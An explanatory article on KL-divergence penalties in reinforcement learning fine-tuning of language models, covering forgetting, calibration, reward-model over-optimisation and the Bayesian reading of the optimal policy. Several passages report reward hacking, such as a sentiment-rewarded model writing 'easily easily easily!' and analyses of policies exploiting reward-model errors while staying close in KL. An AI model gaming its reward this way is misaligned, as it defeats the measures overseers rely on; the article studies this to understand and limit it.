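# KL regularisation against forgetting and overconfidence in fine-tuned language models

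## What are the KL penalty, forgetting and overconfidence?

After basic training on large amounts of text, a language model can already translate, summarise and answer questions to some degree. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further to make it more useful. Much fine-tuning now uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a scoring procedure grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Many developers subtract a KL penalty from the score. The penalty grows with the model's distance from a fixed earlier copy of itself, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard quantity in information theory.

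Researchers claim that the KL penalty helps a model keep its earlier abilities and its calibration, among other benefits. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, list catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities through new training, among the problems the penalty mitigates. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-RFT*, argue that a model should stay close to its starting point to remain well calibrated, meaning that its confidence in an answer matches how often such answers are right. Whether either claim holds depends a good deal on how one defines distance, forgetting and confidence.

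### From next-word prediction to reinforcement learning

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the step until the response is complete. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

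$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. The model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt, which is called a policy in reinforcement learning. KL divergence compares whole distributions, so two models can have the same most likely answer to every question and still have a large KL divergence between them.

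Pretraining adjusts the model until it gives high probability to the token that comes next in a huge body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model continues text and does little else. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 405B receives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gives George W. Bush's name, then continues with executive orders, calendar facts and stray pieces of web pages. A fine-tuned model, Tülu 3 405B, gives the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stops.

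Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first step from one behaviour to the other. It is the same next-token training on a much smaller set of example responses, written by people or by another model. The loss for an example response $y^*$ is $-\log \pi(y^*\mid x)$, so training raises the probability of the example. The model doesn't generate any responses during SFT.

In reinforcement learning, the algorithm samples responses from the current policy (on-policy data), obtains a reward for each, and shifts probability towards responses that scored well. When the reward comes from human preferences, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, which became the standard recipe. First, about 40 contractors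 wrote example responses for SFT. Next, they ranked between four and nine model responses to the same prompt, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. The difference between the numbers for two responses estimates the log odds that a labeller prefers one to the other. Finally, the team trained the policy to raise that number with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. A reward model only approximates human judgement, and past some point its score can keep rising while real quality falls, which is called over-optimisation.

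For mathematics and programming tasks, a program can calculate the reward instead of a reward model. In the example that Shah and colleagues give, the program extracts the final answer from the response, compares it with the known solution and returns 1 or 0. Such verifiable rewards are much harder to exploit than a reward model, but they depend only on the final answer, so a lucky guess after bad reasoning also gets a 1.

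### KL divergence in two directions

For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes, the definition is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{y}P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$ is the average of $\log(P/Q)$ over outcomes drawn from $P$. It is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes the result. In fine-tuning, the policy is the model being trained and the reference is a fixed earlier copy of it. Reverse KL, the usual form of the penalty, is KL(policy || reference) and averages over the policy's outputs. Forward KL is KL(reference || policy) and averages over the reference's outputs.

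Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. After some training, the policy gives A 90% and B 10%. Reverse KL is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats. Forward KL is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats. The table continues the example as the policy's probability of A rises further. Its last column gives the entropy, $-\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y)$, which measures how spread out the policy's probabilities are.

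| Policy (A / B) | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Entropy of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 99 / 1 | 0.64 | 1.61 | 0.06 |
| 100 / 0 | 0.69 | infinite | 0 |

The most important case is the bottom row, where the policy never gives answer B. It has lost half of what the reference model would produce, yet its reverse KL is only 0.69 nats. Reverse KL weights each answer by the policy's probability, so an answer with probability zero drops out of the sum. Forward KL weights by the reference's probability, so the missing answer makes the sum infinite. Reverse KL is even smaller when the lost answer is rarer. If the reference gives an answer one time in twenty, and the policy abandons it while keeping the others in proportion, reverse KL is −ln(0.95), about 0.05 nats.

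Reverse KL heavily penalises answers that the reference model rarely gives. If a policy always gives an answer that the reference gave one time in a thousand, its reverse KL is ln(1000), or 6.9 nats, and this value grows without limit as the reference's probability falls towards zero. The usual penalty therefore strongly discourages new behaviour but, on any given prompt, only weakly protects against losing old behaviour.

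Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retaining by Doing* that the SFT loss also equals a forward KL plus a constant, but this KL is from the distribution of the example responses to the policy. It does not involve the reference model, so SFT pulls the policy towards the examples however far they are from that model.

### The penalised objective

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the policy that maximises expected reward minus a multiple of reverse KL:

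$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the set of training prompts, $r$ is the reward, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the model at the start of reinforcement learning. The KL coefficient β weights the penalty. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues already used this form on GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019).

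The penalty restrains the policy more when β is larger. If answer A in the example earns a reward of 1 and answer B earns 0, then with β = 0.1 the 50/50 policy scores 0.50, the 90/10 policy 0.86 and the 100/0 policy 0.93, so abandoning B scores highest. With β = 1, the scores are 0.50, 0.53 and 0.31, so the 90/10 policy scores highest. Multiplying all rewards by ten affects this ranking in the same way as dividing β by ten. Knowing that a training run "used a KL penalty" is therefore of little use without knowing β and the scale of the rewards.

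Nobody can sum over every possible response, so training software estimates the KL from the responses it has sampled. The log ratio for a response splits into one term per token:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

If the policy gives the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, and the reference gives them 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the log ratios are 0.41, 0 and 0.69, which add up to 1.10. With β = 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.11 from the response's reward, all of it due to the first and third tokens. The sum for a single response can be negative, since the policy may give the response less probability than the reference does. Only the average over many responses estimates the divergence.

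The effect of the KL penalty can depend on how it is implemented. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted the per-token term from the reward, whereas GRPO, an algorithm common in work with verifiable rewards, adds a KL estimate directly to the training loss. Shah and colleagues worked out the gradients and found that the two placements are not interchangeable. If a developer puts the plain log ratio above into the loss, its expected gradient is zero for on-policy data, so on average it does not pull the policy towards the reference, whatever the value of β.

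The formula averages the KL over the training prompts, which affects what the penalty can protect from forgetting. When developers train a model on mathematics problems, they compute the KL only on those problems, so the penalty doesn't directly constrain French translation. Translation can benefit only indirectly, because the same parameters produce both kinds of response. Adding a penalty also doesn't guarantee that the policy stays close to the reference. A run with a small β can drift far, while a run with no penalty can stay close if the training signal is gentle. Even a policy that stays close on the training prompts can drift on others and lose an ability that someone cares about.

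### Catastrophic forgetting

*CapTrack* (2026), a framework for evaluating forgetting in language models, defines catastrophic forgetting as the degradation of previously acquired knowledge during training on new data. Researchers have studied it in neural networks since the 1980s. When the new training is meant to make a model helpful and harmless, the decline on other tasks is also called an "alignment tax", a term Ouyang and colleagues used for the declines they saw in InstructGPT.

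Researchers usually measure forgetting by testing the model on tasks outside the training set before and after training. Chen and colleagues, for instance, trained models on one of three tasks (following instructions, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles) and then tested them on the other two, on competition mathematics and on two sets of safety prompts. They measured forgetting as the average fall in accuracy across the untrained tasks. If accuracy on three such tasks goes from 70% to 66%, from 55% to 56% and from 40% to 34%, the average drop is (4 − 1 + 6) / 3, or 3 percentage points.

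Average accuracy can hide forgetting, because a model that loses ten facts and gains ten others shows no change. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They therefore measure forgetting as the share of individual questions that the model answered correctly before training and wrongly after. This measure needs a correction for guessing, because two models that guess at random on two-option questions would appear to show 25% forgetting.

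A wrong answer after training also does not prove that the model has lost the knowledge. Harmon and colleagues found that a model specialised for programming might respond to a question about a US president with an answer followed by code, which made the answer hard for the scoring software to extract. Including examples in the prompt reduced the problem. Whether an ability is lost or merely hard to elicit may not matter much to a user, but it affects the remedy, since a better prompt can recover an ability that is hard to elicit.

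### Calibration and three kinds of overconfidence

A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct. This is separate from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model that always reports a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that calibration in neural networks could worsen while their classification errors fell.

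The most common summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $N$ answers into groups, or bins $B_m$, of similar confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each, and average the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a model answers ten questions. On six its confidence is 0.9 and three of its answers are right, so accuracy is 0.5 and the gap is 0.4. On the other four its confidence is 0.5 and three answers are right, so accuracy is 0.75 and the gap is 0.25. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.34. The second group adds 0.10 to this total even though the model was underconfident there, because the formula ignores the direction of the gap. A rise in ECE therefore doesn't necessarily mean a rise in overconfidence. ECE also depends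 on the choice of bins. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, while Li and colleagues divided the confidence scale itself into ten, so comparing their figures directly would be unwise.

A larger difficulty is where the confidence number comes from, because "overly confident" has at least three meanings for a language model.

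One kind of overconfidence is that the model's answer probabilities are too high. In a multiple-choice test, researchers can read off the probability that the model gives to the token for each option. If it gives 90% to options that are right 60% of the time, it is overconfident in this sense. Kadavath and colleagues measured calibration this way, including a brief test of models after RLHF, and so did OpenAI in its 2023 report on GPT-4. Such disclosures have become rare. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine more recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any.

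Overconfidence can also mean that the confidence a model states in its response, such as "I am 80% sure", is too high. Users see this stated confidence, which may differ from the model's token probabilities. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), asking an RLHF-trained model for a number can give better calibration than reading its token probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists studies with conflicting conclusions about which signal is better, and found that the ranking can change with the method of comparison even when the answers are identical. A KL penalty affects stated confidence only through the tokens that express it, so it has no term for such statements if the training responses never include them.

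People also call a model overconfident when its samples vary too little. Entropy is the natural measure of this variety, and the extreme case is mode collapse, in which the policy concentrates on a few outputs where the reference model had many. Plain entropy counts two wordings of the same answer as different, so some researchers first group the samples by meaning and compute a "semantic entropy" over the groups. Low entropy is a problem when a model writes the same story for every story request, but not when it gives the one right answer to a question every time. Calibration scores would not detect the repeated story, because a story has no correct answer to check against.

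In their experiments on the KL penalty and calibration, Li and colleagues used a confidence measure that falls between answer probabilities and variety. They sampled ten responses to each question, took the most common final answer, and used the share of samples that agreed with it as the confidence. If nine of the ten answers match, the confidence is 0.9, even if the wording and reasoning differ. Less variety raises this number, but the increase counts as overconfidence only when the majority answer is wrong more often than the agreement implies. Their ECE does not measure how sure the model would say it was if asked.

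## Why was the KL penalty introduced?

Researchers first added the KL penalty because they did not fully trust their rewards. A reward leaves out much of what makes an output good, and a policy trained on it alone can drift into repetitive or nonsensical outputs that score well. The earliest paper also aimed to preserve what the model had learned, but in that case this meant what a normal melody looks like. Protecting unrelated abilities, such as translation in a model trained to follow instructions, became a common justification only later.

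### A melody model that had to stay musical

The KL penalty now used on language models comes from work on music. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a small neural network to predict the next note in melodies from 30,000 songs. The melodies it generated lacked direction, and 63% of their notes belonged to excessively repeated runs. The team then improved the network by reinforcement learning, using a reward based on rules of composition such as staying in key. They knew the rules were an incomplete measure of good music, so they kept a fixed copy of the original network and penalised the trained network's KL divergence from it. They took the idea from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward but is penalised for deviating from a prior policy.

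Three variants of the method almost eliminated the repeated notes. Jaques and colleagues checked whether the network had also kept what it learned from real songs by measuring how probable the new melodies were under the original network. A network trained on the rules alone ended at an average probability of about 0.026 per note, roughly what random choice among the 38 options would give. The penalised variants all stayed higher. This is weak evidence of retention, because the penalised objective rewards that same probability. Listeners preferred the penalised melodies to the original network's, but they did not rate melodies from the rules-only network, so the test can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the rules.

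A second experiment, on text strings that encode drug-like molecules, had more mixed results. The share of valid strings rose from 30% to 36%, but a standard score for drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42 as the network shifted to simple, carbon-heavy molecules. These molecules scored well on other parts of the reward, and carbon was already highly probable under the original network, so the penalty did little to discourage them.

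### From dialogue to human preferences

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, applied the method to chatbots. Their system learned from a fixed set of recorded conversations and could not try out new replies, so it tended to overrate replies on which it had little data. The penalty pulled it back towards realistic ones. They explained the penalty by splitting it into two terms:

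$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big]+H(\pi)$$

The expectation is higher when the policy's responses are probable under the reference model. $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, which they wanted to keep high because dialogue systems often repeat a few dull replies. For the 90/10 policy and 50/50 reference in the earlier example, the two terms are −0.693 and 0.325, which add up to −0.368.

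Later papers call the penalty an "entropy bonus" because of the $H(\pi)$ term. The name is a little misleading, since the penalty is smallest when the policy equals the reference, not when the policy is as varied as possible. If the reference model is narrow, the penalty favours a narrow policy.

Ziegler and colleagues cited both papers when they used the penalty to fine-tune GPT-2 on human preferences. In one task, people picked the most positive or most vividly descriptive continuation of a story excerpt, and the team trained a reward model on 5,000 of these choices. They gave the penalty three purposes, none of which concerned GPT-2's abilities outside the task. It acted as an entropy bonus, and it kept the policy in the range where the reward model was valid. It was also part of the task definition, since people judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.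 Without it, a model rewarded by an automatic sentiment classifier wrote strings such as "easily easily easily!"

The team also noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference model. For some experiments they therefore chose a target distance and let a controller adjust β during training:

$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

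The clip function limits the error $e_t$ to between −0.2 and 0.2. Suppose the target is 10 nats, the value used for positive sentiment. If the measured KL is 15, the relative error is 0.5, the clip reduces it to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. About 35 such updates in a row would double β. If the KL is 9, β falls by 1%. The controller lets a developer choose how far the policy should move from the original model, whereas with a fixed β the developer finds out the distance only afterwards.

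A bug during the project showed that keeping a model close to the original guarantees little about what it writes. The bug reversed the sign of the reward, but the KL penalty still pulled the model towards natural language. The labelling instructions told people to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that, whatever the prompt. The penalty did keep the text fluent.

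### Two purposes, then one

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained larger models to summarise Reddit posts. They wrote that the KL term "serves two purposes": it deters the policy from collapsing to a single mode, and it keeps outputs similar to those the reward model saw in training. They did not include Ziegler's third purpose, probably because people now judged whole summaries and not only their style. The same passage mentions damage to the pretrained policy, but as a reason to give separate parameters to PPO's value function, a network that predicts future reward.

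The reference model changed as well. Stiennon and colleagues measured the KL from a model already trained with SFT on Reddit summaries, and InstructGPT's developers did the same with their own SFT model. A policy identical to such a reference would still lack any ability lost during SFT.

The only reason Ouyang and colleagues gave for InstructGPT's per-token KL penalty was "to mitigate over-optimization of the reward model". When they saw scores fall on public language benchmarks, they added ordinary next-word training on pretraining text to the reinforcement learning updates, a method called the pretraining mix. They also tried increasing the penalty's coefficient, β, but this worked less well.

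### How forgetting became a reason

Research on forgetting already had a method much like the KL penalty. In *Learning without Forgetting*, Li and Hoiem (2016) wanted to teach an image classifier a new task without access to its old training data. For example, to teach a network that recognises objects to recognise scenes as well, they first ran the original network on every scene image and recorded the probabilities it gave to the object labels. They then trained the network on the scene labels while keeping its object probabilities close to the recorded ones.

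Li and Hoiem's method and the KL penalty both compare the model's outputs with those of a frozen copy on inputs from the new task. Li and Hoiem constrained the network's answers to the old task (objects) while it learned a separate set of answers for the new one (scenes), so one network could satisfy both demands. The KL penalty, computed only on the training prompts, constrains the same responses that the reward is meant to change. The penalty is also a reverse KL, whereas Li and Hoiem's loss is closer to forward KL because it weights each label by a softened version of the original network's probability.

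Li and Hoiem acknowledged that new images may be a poor sample of the old task's domain, though their method still worked well in their experiments. They treated joint training on old and new data as an upper bound on their method's performance. InstructGPT's pretraining mix is closer to this joint training than to the KL penalty.

*On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) presented the penalty as a response to "catastrophic forgetting" and listed the papers by Jaques, Ziegler, Stiennon and Ouyang as examples. However, it used "forgetting" to mean losing the original distribution of text. Its example is a model trained to avoid toxic language that ends up producing one nonsensical but non-toxic sequence. Stiennon's team had described the same danger as collapse to a single mode.

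The main theoretical point of Korbak and colleagues is that the penalty changes the kind of problem that training solves. Plain reward maximisation is satisfied by a policy that always gives the top-scoring response. With the penalty, the objective for a given prompt can be rewritten as

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),\qquad \pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

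where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to 1. Since $Z$ doesn't depend on the policy, maximising $J$ is the same as bringing the policy as close as possible to $\pi^*$, a reweighted copy of the reference model. Korbak's team call this distribution matching. Ziegler's team had stated the formula for $\pi^*$ in 2019 without deriving it.

Other distribution-matching methods let the developer choose the target more freely. For example, a developer can specify that half of all generated texts should mention women, which no reward for single responses can express. The paper's experiments tested a way to make such training more stable on tasks like controlling topic and sentiment, but not whether a penalised model keeps its other skills.

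*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) states in its review of related work that practitioners used KL regularisation to stabilise training or prevent reward hacking, and had observed that it "also helps reduce catastrophic forgetting". It cites the InstructGPT paper for the second part. *RL's Razor* is right that forgetting was the later motive, but the citation does not support this well, since Ouyang's team never gave forgetting as a reason for the penalty and found increasing the penalty to be the worse remedy. The introduction also lists Stiennon's paper beside Li and Hoiem's as an approach to forgetting, which was not one of the two purposes that Stiennon's team stated. The main reinforcement learning runs in *RL's Razor* used no explicit KL penalty.

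A year later, the abstract of *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave only the newer motive, describing KL regularisation as widely used to mitigate forgetting and not mentioning reward-model error. Verifiable rewards may explain part of this shift. With them, there is no reward model to over-optimise, so preserving existing capabilities becomes one of the main remaining reasons to keep the penalty.

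### Does the penalty limit reward errors?

The evidence on the penalty's original purpose supports staying close to the starting model more strongly than it supports the penalty itself. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation policies with a range of KL penalty strengths (β) against an early version of their reward model. People liked the summaries more after light optimisation. With heavier optimisation, the reward model predicted further gains, but people liked the summaries less, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with human judgement.

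Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern in detail. Human judgements are expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team used most of these to train smaller proxy reward models. They then trained policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score, which rose and later fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the curve fitted

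$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$ is the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on such things as the size of the proxy. The curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at $d=e^{a/b}$. If the formula holds that far out, a policy has lost everything it gained once its KL is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the KL at the peak.

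*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. In *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024), the researchers used an adaptive β and treated a high KL as a warning sign. They discarded every run that ended with a KL above 20 because, in their experience, larger values accompanied repetitive reward hacking.

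When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping the run would have. At a given distance, it also raised the proxy score without improving the gold score, which widened the gap between them. The team set β to zero in all their other experiments. They tested the penalty with only one size of policy and reward model, and warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to training settings.

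In Ouyang and colleagues' tests of InstructGPT, human ratings were poor with β at 0 and at 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. This seems to conflict with the previous finding, but the two are compatible if the unpenalised run went on too long. The penalty would then be useful for slowing optimisation, but a developer who can detect when quality peaks could stop there and do about as well.

KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of how much a policy has exploited its reward. Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives a KL divergence of only about 6 nats from the initial policy, while reinforcement learning reached a much higher divergence for a similar amount of optimisation. They also noted that a very small but well-targeted change could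 alter a policy's behaviour substantially while keeping the KL divergence small.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out when a policy can gain high reward from reward-model errors while staying close to the reference model. They call limiting the damage from these errors the main purpose of the KL penalty in RLHF, and they treat the reward as true quality plus an error. The result depends on how rare very large errors are under the reference model. Suppose the error has a heavy-tailed distribution and exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. A policy that gives responses with errors above 1,000 one time in a thousand gains at least 1 point of average reward from them, and its reverse KL is only about 0.006 nats. If it instead gives responses with errors above a million one time in a million, the gain is the same and the KL is about 0.00001 nats. The policy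 can therefore gain any amount of reward from errors with almost no KL, while its true quality stays near that of the reference model.

If the error instead has a light tail, exceeding $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$, the first of these policies has a KL divergence of about 1 nat, and using rarer, larger errors doesn't reduce the divergence needed for the same gain. Kwa and colleagues proved that when error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true quality of the optimal policy grow without limit. Under those conditions, over-optimisation of the kind Gao's team measured would not occur at the optimum.

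They then examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, but found none that a policy could exploit without a large KL divergence. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence for a reward gain of about 0.02. But they thought that real reward models probably violate the independence assumption, and concluded that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does. Bounded rewards, such as verifiable rewards of 0 or 1, prevent the heavy-tailed failure altogether.

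## What does the penalised objective ask the model to become?

For each training prompt, the reward, the reference model and β determine exactly one best policy, which is the reweighted reference model $\pi^*$ from the distribution-matching account. A short calculation gives its formula, which leads to predictions about forgetting and confidence. These predictions apply to the end point of ideal training, which a real run may not reach.

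### Deriving the best policy

For a single prompt, the penalised objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Since $r(y)=\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

This looks like a KL divergence, but the terms in the denominator don't add up to 1, so they are not a probability distribution. Dividing them by their sum $Z$ turns them into one:

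$$Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad \pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The denominator is therefore $Z\,\pi^*(y)$, and taking the constant $Z$ out of the sum gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The KL term is zero only when the policy equals $\pi^*$, so $J$ is highest there. The probability of each response under $\pi^*$ is its probability under the reference model multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

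In the earlier example, the reference gave answers A and B 50% each, and the reward was 1 for A and 0 for B. With β = 1, the multipliers are 2.72 for A and 1 for B, so the best policy gives A 73%. This policy scores 0.62, compared with 0.53 for the 90/10 policy. With β = 0.1, the multiplier for A is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the best policy gives A 99.995%.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a popular way to train on human preferences without a separate reward model. The method uses the same formula, solved for the reward instead of the policy.

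### The Bayesian reading

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence, and the best policy as the posterior. In their example, the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive. When β = 1, $e^{r/\beta}$ equals that probability, so the best policy is the reference model's distribution over texts, conditional on the text being inoffensive.

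Suppose the reference gives reply X 70% and reply Y 30%, and the probability of being inoffensive is 0.5 for X and 1 for Y. The products are 0.35 and 0.30, so the posterior gives X 54%. Setting β = 0.5 squares the probabilities of being inoffensive, so the products become 0.175 and 0.30, and X falls to 37%. This would be right after two independent judgements that the text was inoffensive, but there was only one. With β = 0.1, the formula counts that judgement ten times. A small β therefore produces too much certainty, as does the common statistical mistake of treating repeated evidence as independent.

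Korbak, Perez and Buckley used the Bayesian reading to explain why the penalty helps. Even with a perfect reward and full exploration, reward maximisation alone would collapse the policy onto the top-scoring responses. They considered this a loss even when a user wants only one answer, because developers can use the spread of a model's answers to measure its uncertainty. They also acknowledged that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on choosing training settings. This is a large gap, because β determines how much of that spread survives. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), results about what training converges to only suggest what happens in practice, and the Bayesian result probably doesn't hold when a developer drops the penalty and stops at a chosen KL instead.

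### The prediction for forgetting

On training prompts, every response that the reference model could produce keeps some probability, because the formula multiplies its reference probability by a positive number. But the remaining probability can be too small to be useful. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, and a flawed reward model scores the correct answer one point below the wrong ones. With β = 0.1, the best policy gives the correct answer about 0.002% of the time.

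The formula doesn't cover prompts outside the training set, because the penalty isn't applied to them. The claim that a KL penalty preserves untrained abilities therefore has to rest on experiments rather than this derivation.

The derivation suggests that training can protect an ability by including prompts for it and giving every response to those prompts the same reward. The multipliers then cancel, so the best policy on those prompts is the reference model.

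### The prediction for confidence

Consider a large group of questions that the model can't tell apart. Answer A is right for 60% of them and answer B for 40%, and the reference model gives A 60% and B 40%, so it is perfectly calibrated. A correct answer earns a reward of 1. Because the model can't distinguish the questions, it has to give A the same probability on all of them. A then earns 0.6 on average and B earns 0.4, so the odds of A under the best policy are

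$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{0.6}{0.4}\,e^{(0.6-0.4)/\beta}$$

| β | Probability of A | Share of questions where A is right | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 1 | 65% | 60% | 0.529 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 0.561 |
| 0.1 | 92% | 60% | 0.583 |
| 0.02 | 99.997% | 60% | 0.600 |

The model learns nothing new about the questions here, yet its probability for A rises at every finite β. A finite penalty therefore slows the loss of calibration but doesn't prevent it. Because the reward depends on whether answers are right, not on whether probabilities are calibrated, always giving the likelier answer yields the highest average reward. The KL divergence this adds is also limited. Going from 60% to 100% on A adds −ln(0.6), or 0.51 nats. With β = 0.02, this subtracts only 0.01 from the objective, while the average reward rises by 0.08.

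The example assumes a calibrated reference. If the reference instead gave A a probability of 40% when A was right 60% of the time, the same training would improve calibration at first, and the optimal policy would be perfectly calibrated at a β of about 0.25. At a lower β, the optimal policy would be overconfident. Measured calibration also depends on how close a training run gets to the optimum.

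Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, found a close parallel with human preferences. Suppose 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other, and a perfect reward model captures this. The difference between the two rewards is the log odds, about 0.04. If the reference gives each response 50%, the best policy reproduces the 51/49 split at β = 1. At β = 0.02, a value that worked well for InstructGPT, it would give the majority's choice 88%, and at β = 0.01 it would give it 98%. With a large β, the policy instead inherits any bias in the reference.

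Xiao and colleagues therefore replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, whose optimum matches the reward model's preferences exactly. In their tests, this reduced the mismatch by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. But the new objective no longer keeps the model close to the reference model, and they had to restrict the method to responses that resemble natural language.

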